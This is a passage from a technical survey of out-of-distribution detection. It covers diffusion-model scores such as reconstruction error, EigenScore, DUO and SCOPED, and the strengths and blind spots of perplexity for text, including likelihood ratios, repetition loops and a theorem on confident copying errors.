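Two remedies from earlier generative models also apply to diffusion models. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the typicality test to single images, using a likelihood bound, and reports significant gains. Its OOD images are house numbers and artificial images, such as single-colour ones. These are mostly simpler than photographs, and a typicality test works best on such images.

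The other remedy is to model embeddings instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed the probability-flow likelihood on the outputs of pre-trained encoders and found it on par with the best existing detectors. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal score if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, which is the assumption behind Bishop's rule. For unfamiliar photographs, this assumption may be more realistic in embedding space than in pixel space, where most points would look like static.

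A better density model is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the embeddings of an ImageNet classifier and gradually replaced its covariance with a trivial one. As they did so, the likelihood of in-distribution test images fell, but the detection AUROC rose steadily.

### Rebuilding an input from noise

A diffusion reconstruction score adds noise to the input at a chosen level, removes it with the model, and measures how far the result is from the original:

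$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\|x - D(x + \sigma z)\|^2$$

This version denoises in one step. Other versions remove the noise gradually, which requires running the network many times, or replace the squared distance with a measure of perceived similarity.

Noise replaces the short code of an autoencoder as the bottleneck. With too little noise, the input is still plainly visible and the model can rebuild almost anything by changing very little. With too much, the one-step denoiser ignores the input and returns the average training image. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that the average score of OOD data minus that of familiar data then approaches

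$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Q - \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_P + \|\mu_Q - \mu_P\|^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the OOD data $Q$ and the familiar data $P$. House numbers have a lower total pixel variance than CIFAR-10 photographs and roughly the same mean. At high noise, the score would therefore rank the house numbers as more normal, for the same reason that a Gaussian density does.

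The first methods used several reconstructions of each image. DDPM-OOD (2023) rebuilds the image from many noise levels, which takes 350 evaluations of the network. LMD, from the same year, hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in. It needs 10,000 evaluations, or about 191 seconds per image on the GPU that Javid and colleagues used. DiffPath (2024) follows an image along its path to noise for ten steps, without reconstructing it, and records the score function and how fast it changes.

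One-step errors can work well on data with few dimensions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and tends to overrate actions missing from the record. Their detector adds noise to a proposed action at a random level, denoises it once given the current state, and flags the action if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded data. On simulated robots it separated unfamiliar actions more reliably than a variational autoencoder did. They penalise a flagged action only if a learned model predicts that it leads to an unfamiliar or less valuable state, because an unrecorded action may be an improvement. The average performance on nine tasks was 93.2 with this rule and 91.6 when they penalised all flagged actions equally.

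### A perfect denoiser can still rank inputs backwards

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that denoising error should be higher on unfamiliar data because a denoiser optimal for one distribution cannot beat, on data from a second distribution, the denoiser optimal for that second distribution. The premise is true, but it compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of data.

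Javid and colleagues work out what this comparison involves. Let $D_P$ and $D_Q$ be the optimal denoisers for the familiar and OOD data, and let $R_P$ and $R_Q$ be the average squared error of each on its own data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|x - D_P\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_P\|x - D_P\|^2 = (R_Q - R_P) + \mathbb{E}_Q\|D_Q - D_P\|^2$$

The last term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. The term in brackets is the difference in difficulty, which is negative if the OOD data are easier to denoise. The formula has the same structure as the entropy explanation of likelihood, with difficulty in place of entropy.

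In the bell-curve example, the training data have variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, so the optimal denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.8. Suppose the OOD data have the same mean but variance 1. A denoiser optimal for the OOD data would have an error of 0.5, and using the one for the training data instead adds 0.18, for a total of 0.68. This is below 0.8, so the OOD data look more normal than the training data even though the denoiser is optimal for the training data.

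Javid and colleagues checked this on images by training an extra denoiser on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty, depending on the noise level. The AUROC of reconstruction error was 0.148 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 after training on CIFAR-100. Better training probably would not remove this failure, because it comes from the score itself.

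They also describe a failure that does not depend on simplicity. Suppose the familiar data are the two points $-1$ and $+1$, and an unfamiliar input lies at 0. Under heavy noise, a noisy value could have come from either familiar point, so the denoiser returns something close to 0. The unfamiliar input then has almost no error, while both familiar points have an error of about 1. Under light noise, the familiar points correctly have the lower error. Bouman and Heskes' autoencoder failed on a similar input, a blend of two digits, which it reconstructed better than any real digit.

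### EigenScore measures the remaining uncertainty

The denoiser in this example returns 0 because it is torn between two answers, and the size of its uncertainty can reveal the unfamiliar input. The posterior covariance describes how widely the clean inputs that fit a noisy one are spread. It follows from the derivative of the denoiser:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2\, \nabla D(x_\sigma)$$

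When a noisy value is near 0, both $-1$ and $+1$ remain plausible, so the variance is close to 1. Noisy versions of the familiar points fall near 0 less often, so their average variance is lower. The method depends on the variance differing between inputs in this way. If the data follow a single bell curve, the covariance is the same at every input and cannot separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

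EigenScore sums the three largest eigenvalues of this matrix over several noise levels. These eigenvalues measure the uncertainty in the three most uncertain directions. Shoushtari and colleagues estimate them by slightly changing the noisy image and observing how the denoiser's output changes. With the same settings throughout, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.834 over 12 pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and CelebA faces, compared with 0.652 for denoising error. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.869.

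Their headline average is slightly higher, at 0.869, but they tuned the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation sets with 500 images from the OOD dataset. Tuning mattered most for CIFAR-100 against faces, where the AUROC was 0.700 with it and 0.448 without it. The method is also slow, taking about 7,000 evaluations, or 9.5 seconds, per image.

### DUO combines error and sensitivity

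DUO uses reconstruction error together with the sensitivity of the network's internal activations. It adds noise to the image, nudges the result in 32 random directions, and records how one intermediate layer responds. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. Javid and colleagues measure an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. After standardising both scores on familiar images, they combine them:

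$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_{\text{error}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}(x)$$

They choose the layer and the weight $\gamma$ without OOD data, using rotated and upside-down copies of familiar images as substitutes. This should work less well when familiar images have no natural orientation, as with microscope slides. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Training data | OOD images | Error only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
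|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

On dataset pairs where reconstruction error is lower for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones, the combined score separates the two mostly through sensitivity. The combination is not always better than its parts, because its fixed weight includes reconstruction error even when that error is misleading. For CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the score would have been better without it.

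DUO's average of 0.897 is about 6 points above EigenScore's 0.838 in the same tests, and it takes only 0.28 seconds per image. The advantage was larger on some bigger images. With a model trained on 256 × 256 photographs of human faces, DUO detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for the next best method. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.208 for DDPM-OOD.

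### Scores from slope, curvature and path

SCOPED compares the steepness of the log-density with its curvature. With $s(x) = -\nabla \log p(x)$, its statistic is

$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla s(x)}$$

Under mild conditions, the numerator and denominator have the same average over the distribution. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, $T(x) = \|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for ordinary samples and 0 at the centre. The centre therefore looks abnormal even though it has the highest density. For other distributions, ordinary inputs may not have values near 1, even though the averages are equal. SCOPED therefore estimates how $T$ is distributed over familiar inputs and flags inputs whose values are rare, whether high or low. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the more abnormal result.

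The whole computation takes two evaluations of the network and two derivatives, which require about the same amount of compute. The average AUROC over nine pairs was 0.892, but it was 0.477 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Choosing the best noise level for each pair in hindsight would have raised these figures to 0.944 and 0.768, so much of the difficulty is in choosing the noise level in advance.

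SCOPED used one model, trained on celebrity faces, for every pair of datasets, including pairs without faces. For those pairs, the model's score function describes the density of faces rather than that of the familiar data. Only the last step, which records the usual values of $T$, uses the familiar data, so in those tests the diffusion model serves more as a way of measuring images than as a model of their density.

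Abdi and colleagues do something similar for medical images. They follow an image for five steps towards noise, sum the score function and its rate of change along the way, and flag totals that are rare among familiar images. In their near-OOD tests, the unfamiliar images come from classes left out of training, such as diseased tissue when the familiar images are healthy. In the far-OOD tests, they come from other datasets. Abdi and colleagues trained one model on a large set of colour medical images and another on a large set of greyscale ones, then reused the matching model on each of six benchmarks. The average AUROCs were:

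| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.563 | 0.354 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Diffusion trajectory | 0.833 | 0.937 |

The trajectory score took 55 milliseconds per image, and the reconstruction score took 940. Abdi and colleagues point out that diffusion models can rebuild diseased tissue faithfully, so a reconstruction score can miss it. Unlike a trajectory score, though, a reconstruction can show where the anomaly is.

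Reusing a model works only if its training data are suitable. For detecting unfamiliar blood cells, the AUROC was 0.886 with a model trained on familiar blood cells and 0.896 with one trained on a larger set of pathology images. It fell to 0.775 when the training data were a mixture of medical datasets and to 0.597 when they were ImageNet photographs.

### How far the comparisons agree

*SCOPED* and Javid et al. report results for several of the same methods. The third and fourth columns below show AUROCs averaged over the same nine pairs, with CIFAR-10, house numbers or faces as the familiar data. The last column shows the average over the three pairs with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

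| Method | Evaluations per image | *SCOPED*, nine pairs | Javid and colleagues, nine pairs | Javid and colleagues, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 1,000 | 0.652 | 0.618 | 0.482 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.609 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.637 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.695 |
| SCOPED | 2, plus 2 derivatives | 0.892 | 0.803 | 0.616 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | – | 0.925 | 0.577 |
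| DUO | 197 | – | 0.969 | 0.680 |

The two sets of results differ by up to 14 points for the same method and rank DDPM-OOD and DiffPath in opposite orders. DUO's 6-point lead over EigenScore is therefore only as reliable as their shared test setup, which scored 500 familiar and 500 OOD images per pair.

None of the methods that Javid and colleagues tested detects CIFAR-10 images well after training on CIFAR-100. The best, DUO, reaches an AUROC of only 0.657, compared with 0.876 when it is trained on CIFAR-10 and has to detect CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100's hundred varied classes probably have fewer distinctive features for a model to learn, so CIFAR-10 images hardly stand out.

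## How well does perplexity detect unfamiliar text?

The image results are only a rough guide to perplexity, because style, topic and length all affect how predictable a text is. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested perplexity on 14 pairs of English datasets. They fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts, continuing its training on that smaller dataset, and used its perplexity as the OOD score. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a network of similar size, to classify the same texts and used its maximum softmax probability.

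Two of the pairs have a semantic shift, because the OOD texts belong to classes left out of training. The other 12 have mainly a background shift. They pair different collections of reviews, or different collections for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Familiar text | OOD text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
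|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Inference (RTE) | Inference (SNLI) | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
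| Inference (MNLI) | Inference (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on every background pair except the last one in the table, and worse on both semantic pairs. On 20 further pairs made from five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.606 and 0.927, while confidence never exceeded 0.592.

An AUROC of 0.602 is too low for most practical purposes. To catch 95% of the articles on new topics, the perplexity detector would have to flag 88.5% of the articles on familiar ones. The score is low partly because the two groups of articles are hard to separate. Even a simple word-count classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on examples from both groups reached only 0.720. But the same kind of classifier separated full film reviews from business reviews perfectly, while perplexity reached only 0.779, so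 perplexity can miss a lot of evidence that word counts capture.

### Why style outweighs meaning

Arora and colleagues explain the pattern with the same split into independent semantic and background features that Ren and colleagues used. The likelihood includes both parts, but only the semantic features $\phi_s$ affect the classifier's probability for a class $y$, because the background cancels out:

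$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$$

In most texts, only a few words reveal the class, while style and common vocabulary affect nearly every token.

Suppose a news article has 200 tokens, and an unfamiliar topic raises the surprisal of five of them by 6 bits each. The article's total surprisal rises by 30 bits, but its average rises by only 0.15 bits per token. A change of style that raises every token's surprisal by half a bit raises the average by 0.5 bits per token. If the averages of ordinary articles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, and those of the OOD articles have the same spread, the AUROC is about 0.58 for the new topic and 0.76 for the new style.

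A better language model would not necessarily remove this weakness. Arora and colleagues also simulated data with 40 semantic and 160 background values, whose true density they knew. Classifier confidence still generally detected semantic shifts better than the true density. Confidence did not get better at detecting background shifts as they grew larger, because the ideal classifier gives background values no weight.

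Detecting a background shift isn't always useful. A classifier trained on film-review sentences was 93.8% accurate on new sentences of that kind and 94.4% accurate on business reviews, yet perplexity would flag nearly all of the business reviews. For such cases, Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain instead of rejecting inputs.

Perplexity and confidence both did poorly on most of eight challenge sets that researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. For one set, annotators changed as few words as possible in each film review to reverse its verdict. Perplexity detected these edited reviews with an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence with 0.637, as one would expect if only a few words differ. Perplexity reached 0.983 on a set built from fixed sentence templates, but it fell below 0.5 on the other six, which means it tended to rate the unfamiliar text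 as more familiar. Its lowest AUROC was 0.045. Confidence never fell below 0.5, but it exceeded 0.65 on only one set.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

A likelihood ratio can cancel much of the background, as Ren and colleagues did for DNA with a second model trained on damaged data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, get the second model for free. They fine-tune a large language model on the in-distribution text and keep the original, pretrained version as the background model:

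$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

Using likelihood alone as the score assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish. Real users mostly send meaningful language. A model pretrained on an enormous range of text approximates what they might send much better than a uniform distribution does, although nobody knows the true distribution of OOD inputs.

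Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model on legal documents. These invented costs, in bits per token, show how the ratio can correct a backwards ranking:

| Text | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Recipe | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The recipe has a lower perplexity than the contract even under the fine-tuned model, because recipes are simple. But fine-tuning made only the contract easier to predict, so the ratio ranks the recipe as less familiar.

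Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Mistral, two openly available families of language models. With the version of Llama 2 that has 7 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

| Familiar text | OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five types of voice command (SNIPS) | Two other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
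| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary email (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The results for voice commands and assistant requests matter most because these are semantic shifts, which perplexity handles badly. The ratio also beat an earlier method that uses no class labels either. But a method that uses labels reached 0.982 on the assistant requests. At a threshold that catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests, the ratio wrongly flagged 38% of the legitimate ones.

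The figure of 0.008 is weak evidence about perplexity, because Zhang and colleagues used the total likelihood without dividing by length, and the newsgroup posts are far longer than the film-review sentences. Arora and colleagues had seen the same failure when full film reviews were the familiar text and short review sentences were the OOD text. The total likelihood had an AUROC near 0, while perplexity reached 0.969. Length may also have helped the ratio in the newsgroup test, because the fine-tuned model's advantage adds up over a long familiar post. The table therefore shows that the ratio works well, but not how much it improves on perplexity.

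Length also complicates the result for text messages. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested scores based on a model's internal activations on the same collection. One of them separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Longer messages get a lower total likelihood, so length could also explain part of the 0.960 for likelihood, but nobody has tested likelihood on messages of similar length.

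Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation for why the ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, which breaks the assumption that OOD text is natural language. If both models assign a misspelled word a low probability, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes that evidence. Fine-tuning the background model on examples of spam raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000, but this means training the detector on the kind of text it is supposed to detect.

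Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, criticise the ratio on similar grounds, because it relies on the original model covering every anomaly. They also think it takes too much computation, since each input has to pass through two large models.

### Short questions

The ratio is less reliable on questions, which are often too short to contain much evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer too. For instance, a model specialised in mathematics answered a simple question about nuclear power plants with needless arithmetic. The researchers tried the ratio on the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question.

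| Model | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes-or-no questions | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | Everyday physics | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law | Yes-or-no questions | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Law | Everyday physics | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone, the only version that always did better than guessing, although it was not always the best. The version that worked best for the mathematics model ranked familiar and unfamiliar text in almost exactly the wrong order for the law model, so someone who had tested only the mathematics model would have chosen the wrong version for the law model.

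### A similar correction for AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text often treat low perplexity as suspicious because language models tend to produce predictable prose, but formal human writing is predictable too. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that raw perplexity from GPT-2 ranked formal human texts as more machine-like than informal ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. Dividing the likelihood by a model-based estimate of how probable the text would be for a human writer lowered the AUROC to 0.51, which is about chance, as it should be when both groups are human. As with unfamiliar topics, perplexity mostly reflected style, and a ratio removed much of that influence.

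### Does perplexity measure familiarity?

Developers rarely publish what they trained a large model on, so researchers often use perplexity to estimate how familiar a text is to it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked this with OLMo, a language model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They started from a set of simple true and false statements and altered them in various ways, for example by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each statement, they looked up how often every sequence of six consecutive tokens occurs in Dolma. If $c(g_i)$ is the count for the $i$-th of $m$ sequences, their measure of familiarity is

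$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right)$$

The correlation between this measure and OLMo's average perplexity was −0.69. Versions of the statements with more common sequences had lower perplexity, as expected if perplexity tracks familiarity.

The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Each data point is an average over one version of the dataset, and the reported statistics imply only 12 versions. Even if these were independent, the correlation's 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. The averages also hide how much perplexity varies between statements, which matters because a detector has to rank single texts. Typos and stray punctuation break up common sequences and also make text harder to predict, so the check may mostly show that perplexity detects damaged text. It doesn't establish that perplexity can tell a well-written text on a rare subject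 from one on a common subject.

The count is also an imperfect standard. If one of a statement's ten sequences occurs a million times in the corpus and the others never occur, the average is 100,000. If all ten occur 1,000 times each, the average is only 1,000, although more of the statement is familiar.

Haller and colleagues used the measure to study how well models separate true and false statements internally. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell the two apart from a model's activations. With Llama 3.1, typos, punctuation and unusual word order lowered the probes' performance roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation hurt the probes more but did not measurably raise perplexity. The model may have seen plenty of French and Spanish, so that the translations were familiar. Averaging per token may also have hidden the difference, as it did when GPT-2 gave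 Russian a lower perplexity than English. In either case, low perplexity did not mean that the model's internal representations worked as well as they had on the original text.

Low perplexity also did not predict which subjects a model had learned robustly. When Haller and colleagues altered the questions, the probes still performed well on electrical engineering, where perplexity had started relatively high, but their performance dropped sharply on American history, where perplexity had started lower.

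### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

For a classifier of film reviews, the in-distribution data are the reviews in its training set. The in-distribution data are less obvious for a model trained on much of the web. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability under the distribution of the training inputs is below some threshold. Spam and insults would then be in-distribution for a model trained on the whole web, because the web contains a lot of both.

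Many researchers define in-distribution text more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues include only the fine-tuning data. Saghir counts text as OOD if it differs from what a system is supposed to receive, even if the model saw similar text in pretraining. Under this definition, toxic messages are OOD for a system meant for civil conversation. Ganguly and colleagues likewise treat a collection of safe prompts as in-distribution and harmful prompts as OOD.

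The same input can be in-distribution under one of these definitions and out-of-distribution under another. If a customer asks a flight-booking assistant for a love poem, the request resembles text the underlying model was trained on but has nothing to do with booking flights. The pretrained model's perplexity measures how well the request fits web text. To measure how well it fits the requests the assistant should handle, the company needs examples of those requests and a score that uses them, such as the ratio.

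Inputs can be unfamiliar even under the broad definition. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, argue that very large models are still limited by their training data and can fail on rare cases and new domains. They also give the example of a model trained before 2023, which may answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The question is as ordinary as it was before his transfer, so its perplexity doesn't indicate that the answer is out of date.

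Yang and colleagues note that companies that offer their models only through an online interface often don't provide the token probabilities needed to compute perplexity. An operator can compute it with a different, openly available model, but the result measures how familiar the text is to that model, whose training data may be quite different.

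## Which abnormal text escapes a perplexity threshold?

A perplexity detector usually flags a text only if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies this rule to search security logs for intrusions. A language model trained on normal logs scores each new entry in the context of earlier ones. The method assumes that attacks produce entries with unusual vocabulary, syntax or order, which are hard for the model to predict.

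A threshold that flags only high perplexity misses text that is abnormal because it is too predictable. An ordinary log entry repeated ten thousand times in a row may be a sign of trouble, but each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

### How predictable is normal text?

For text that a model generates itself, the equipartition result of Mudireddy and colleagues gives the perplexity to expect. At position $t$, the model has a probability distribution $p_t$ for the next token, with entropy $H(p_t)$. For a long text sampled from the model, the log-perplexity is very likely to be close to the average of these entropies:

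$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p_t(x_t) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H(p_t)$$

On average, the negative log-probability of a sampled token equals the entropy at that position, whatever came before. The differences between the two are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend on one another. If the differences are bounded, the variance of their average over $n$ tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, even if the model behaves differently in different parts of the text.

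Mudireddy and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two tokens and repeats the previous one with a probability of 0.9. A repeat costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits and a switch costs $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.32$ bits, so the entropy at every position is $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32$, or about 0.47 bits. Long texts then have these perplexities:

| Text | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
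| Typical sample, with about 10% switches | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Constant repetition | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| Constant alternation | 3.32 | 10 |
| Tokens chosen by tossing a fair coin | 1.74 | 3.33 |

A detector that flags perplexities above 2 catches the alternation and the coin tosses but accepts the constant repetition. A two-sided detector that also flags perplexities below 1.2 catches all three.

The lower cut-off works only for long texts. Under this model, ten repeats in a row have a probability of 35%, so a short run of one token is normal, while a hundred in a row have a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Ten switches in a row have a probability of only 1 in 10 billion. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so text that is too predictable can have a perplexity only slightly below normal, and it takes many tokens to tell such a small difference from chance.

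### Why loops have low perplexity

Repeated text can be even more predictable to a real language model than to this two-token model, because a real model uses the earlier repetitions in its context to predict the next one. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes language models for reading scanned documents, cites a 2019 finding by Holtzman and colleagues that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested this by giving a model a passage that repeated one short sentence. The probabilities of the sentence's tokens rose quickly, then levelled off close to 1.

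Suppose encoding a ten-token sentence takes 4 bits per token the first time and 0.1 bits per token on each repeat. The sentence alone has a perplexity of 16. Text made of 20 copies of it averages about 0.3 bits per token, so its perplexity is only 1.23.

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, noticed the same problem in generated text. They had Pythia, an openly available language model, continue quotations from Wikipedia, and collected the passages in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Some outputs degenerated into loops, which had surprisingly low perplexity even when scored without the preceding text. They concluded that perplexity alone is not enough to detect degenerate text, but they give a single example and do not measure how often this happens.

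Repetition can also keep a user prompt's perplexity low. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored prompts with GPT-2. Those that ended in 20 exclamation marks all had a perplexity below 18, even though few people write like that.

Generated text has long been known to fall into loops. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model continue passages by always choosing the most probable token. On average, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attribute much of this to likelihood training, which they think makes models assign too much probability to repeats.

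Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that it has returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of the outputs it collected, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether the cause is repetition in the training data or something in the trained network.

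### What else would a lower cut-off flag?

Adding a lower cut-off catches loops, but it also flags text that the model has memorized. Mudireddy and colleagues scored excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 3.1 8B. The model's entropy averaged 0.11 bits per token on the *Alice* excerpt, and the log-perplexity of both excerpts was several standard deviations below the entropy. Such passages are extremely familiar to the model, so flagging them as OOD would be a mistake. Standard wording such as licence terms could cause false alarms for the same reason.

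Low perplexity does not prove that a text was in the training data either. Wuhrmann and colleagues divided their low-perplexity passages into 4,701 overlapping sequences of six tokens and searched for each one in Pythia's training corpus. They found 41% of them, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search tool used a different tokenizer and could have missed some matches. About a fifth of the sequences repeated part of the prompt, which can make text predictable even if it was not in the training data.

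Comparing a text's log-perplexity with the model's entropy on the same text would not solve the problem. In the two-token example, the entropy is the same at every position, but a real model becomes more certain as a loop continues, so its entropy falls along with the log-perplexity. Some of the long texts that Mudireddy and colleagues generated with Llama were repetitive, yet their log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy.

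Suppose a model in a loop gives the expected token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The log-perplexity is 0.014 bits and the entropy 0.081 bits. The gap between them would take about 900 tokens to reach three standard deviations, whereas the perplexity of 1.01 is conspicuously low from the start. A loop detector therefore needs either a fixed lower cut-off on perplexity or a count of repeated phrases. Counting also distinguishes a loop from a memorised page of a novel, which repeats few of its phrases.

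### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

A model can also get an input wrong while its perplexity stays close to the minimum. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple copying task. The model receives a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string. It always outputs the bit to which it assigns the higher probability.

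The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most language models, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model must have compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. Most common position encodings meet this condition. Finally, there must be an infinite string $\alpha$ whose first $n$ bits the model copies correctly for every $n$, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1/2.

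Under these conditions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model copies incorrectly, even though

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

Perplexity here is that of the correct copy, given the input. If the model is completely certain about $\alpha$, so that $\gamma = 0$, this perplexity approaches 1 as these wrongly copied strings get longer.

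The proof relies on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Under this theorem, a compact decoder-only Transformer gives nearly the same prediction for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same token and differ in a small enough share of their tokens. Flipping one bit of a very long string changes only a tiny share of it, so the model produces the same output as before, which is now wrong in one place. This error lowers the log-probability of the correct copy, but only by a limited amount, because the proof assumes that no probability falls below a tiny minimum. Dividing that amount by $N$ makes it negligible.

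For example, suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 bits and gives each bit a probability of 0.999. If one bit of the input changes, the model still predicts the old bit and gives the correct one a probability of 0.001. That bit adds about 10 bits of negative log-probability, and the other 999 add about 1.4 in total. The average is 0.011 bits, so the correct copy has a perplexity of only 1.008 even though the model gets it wrong.

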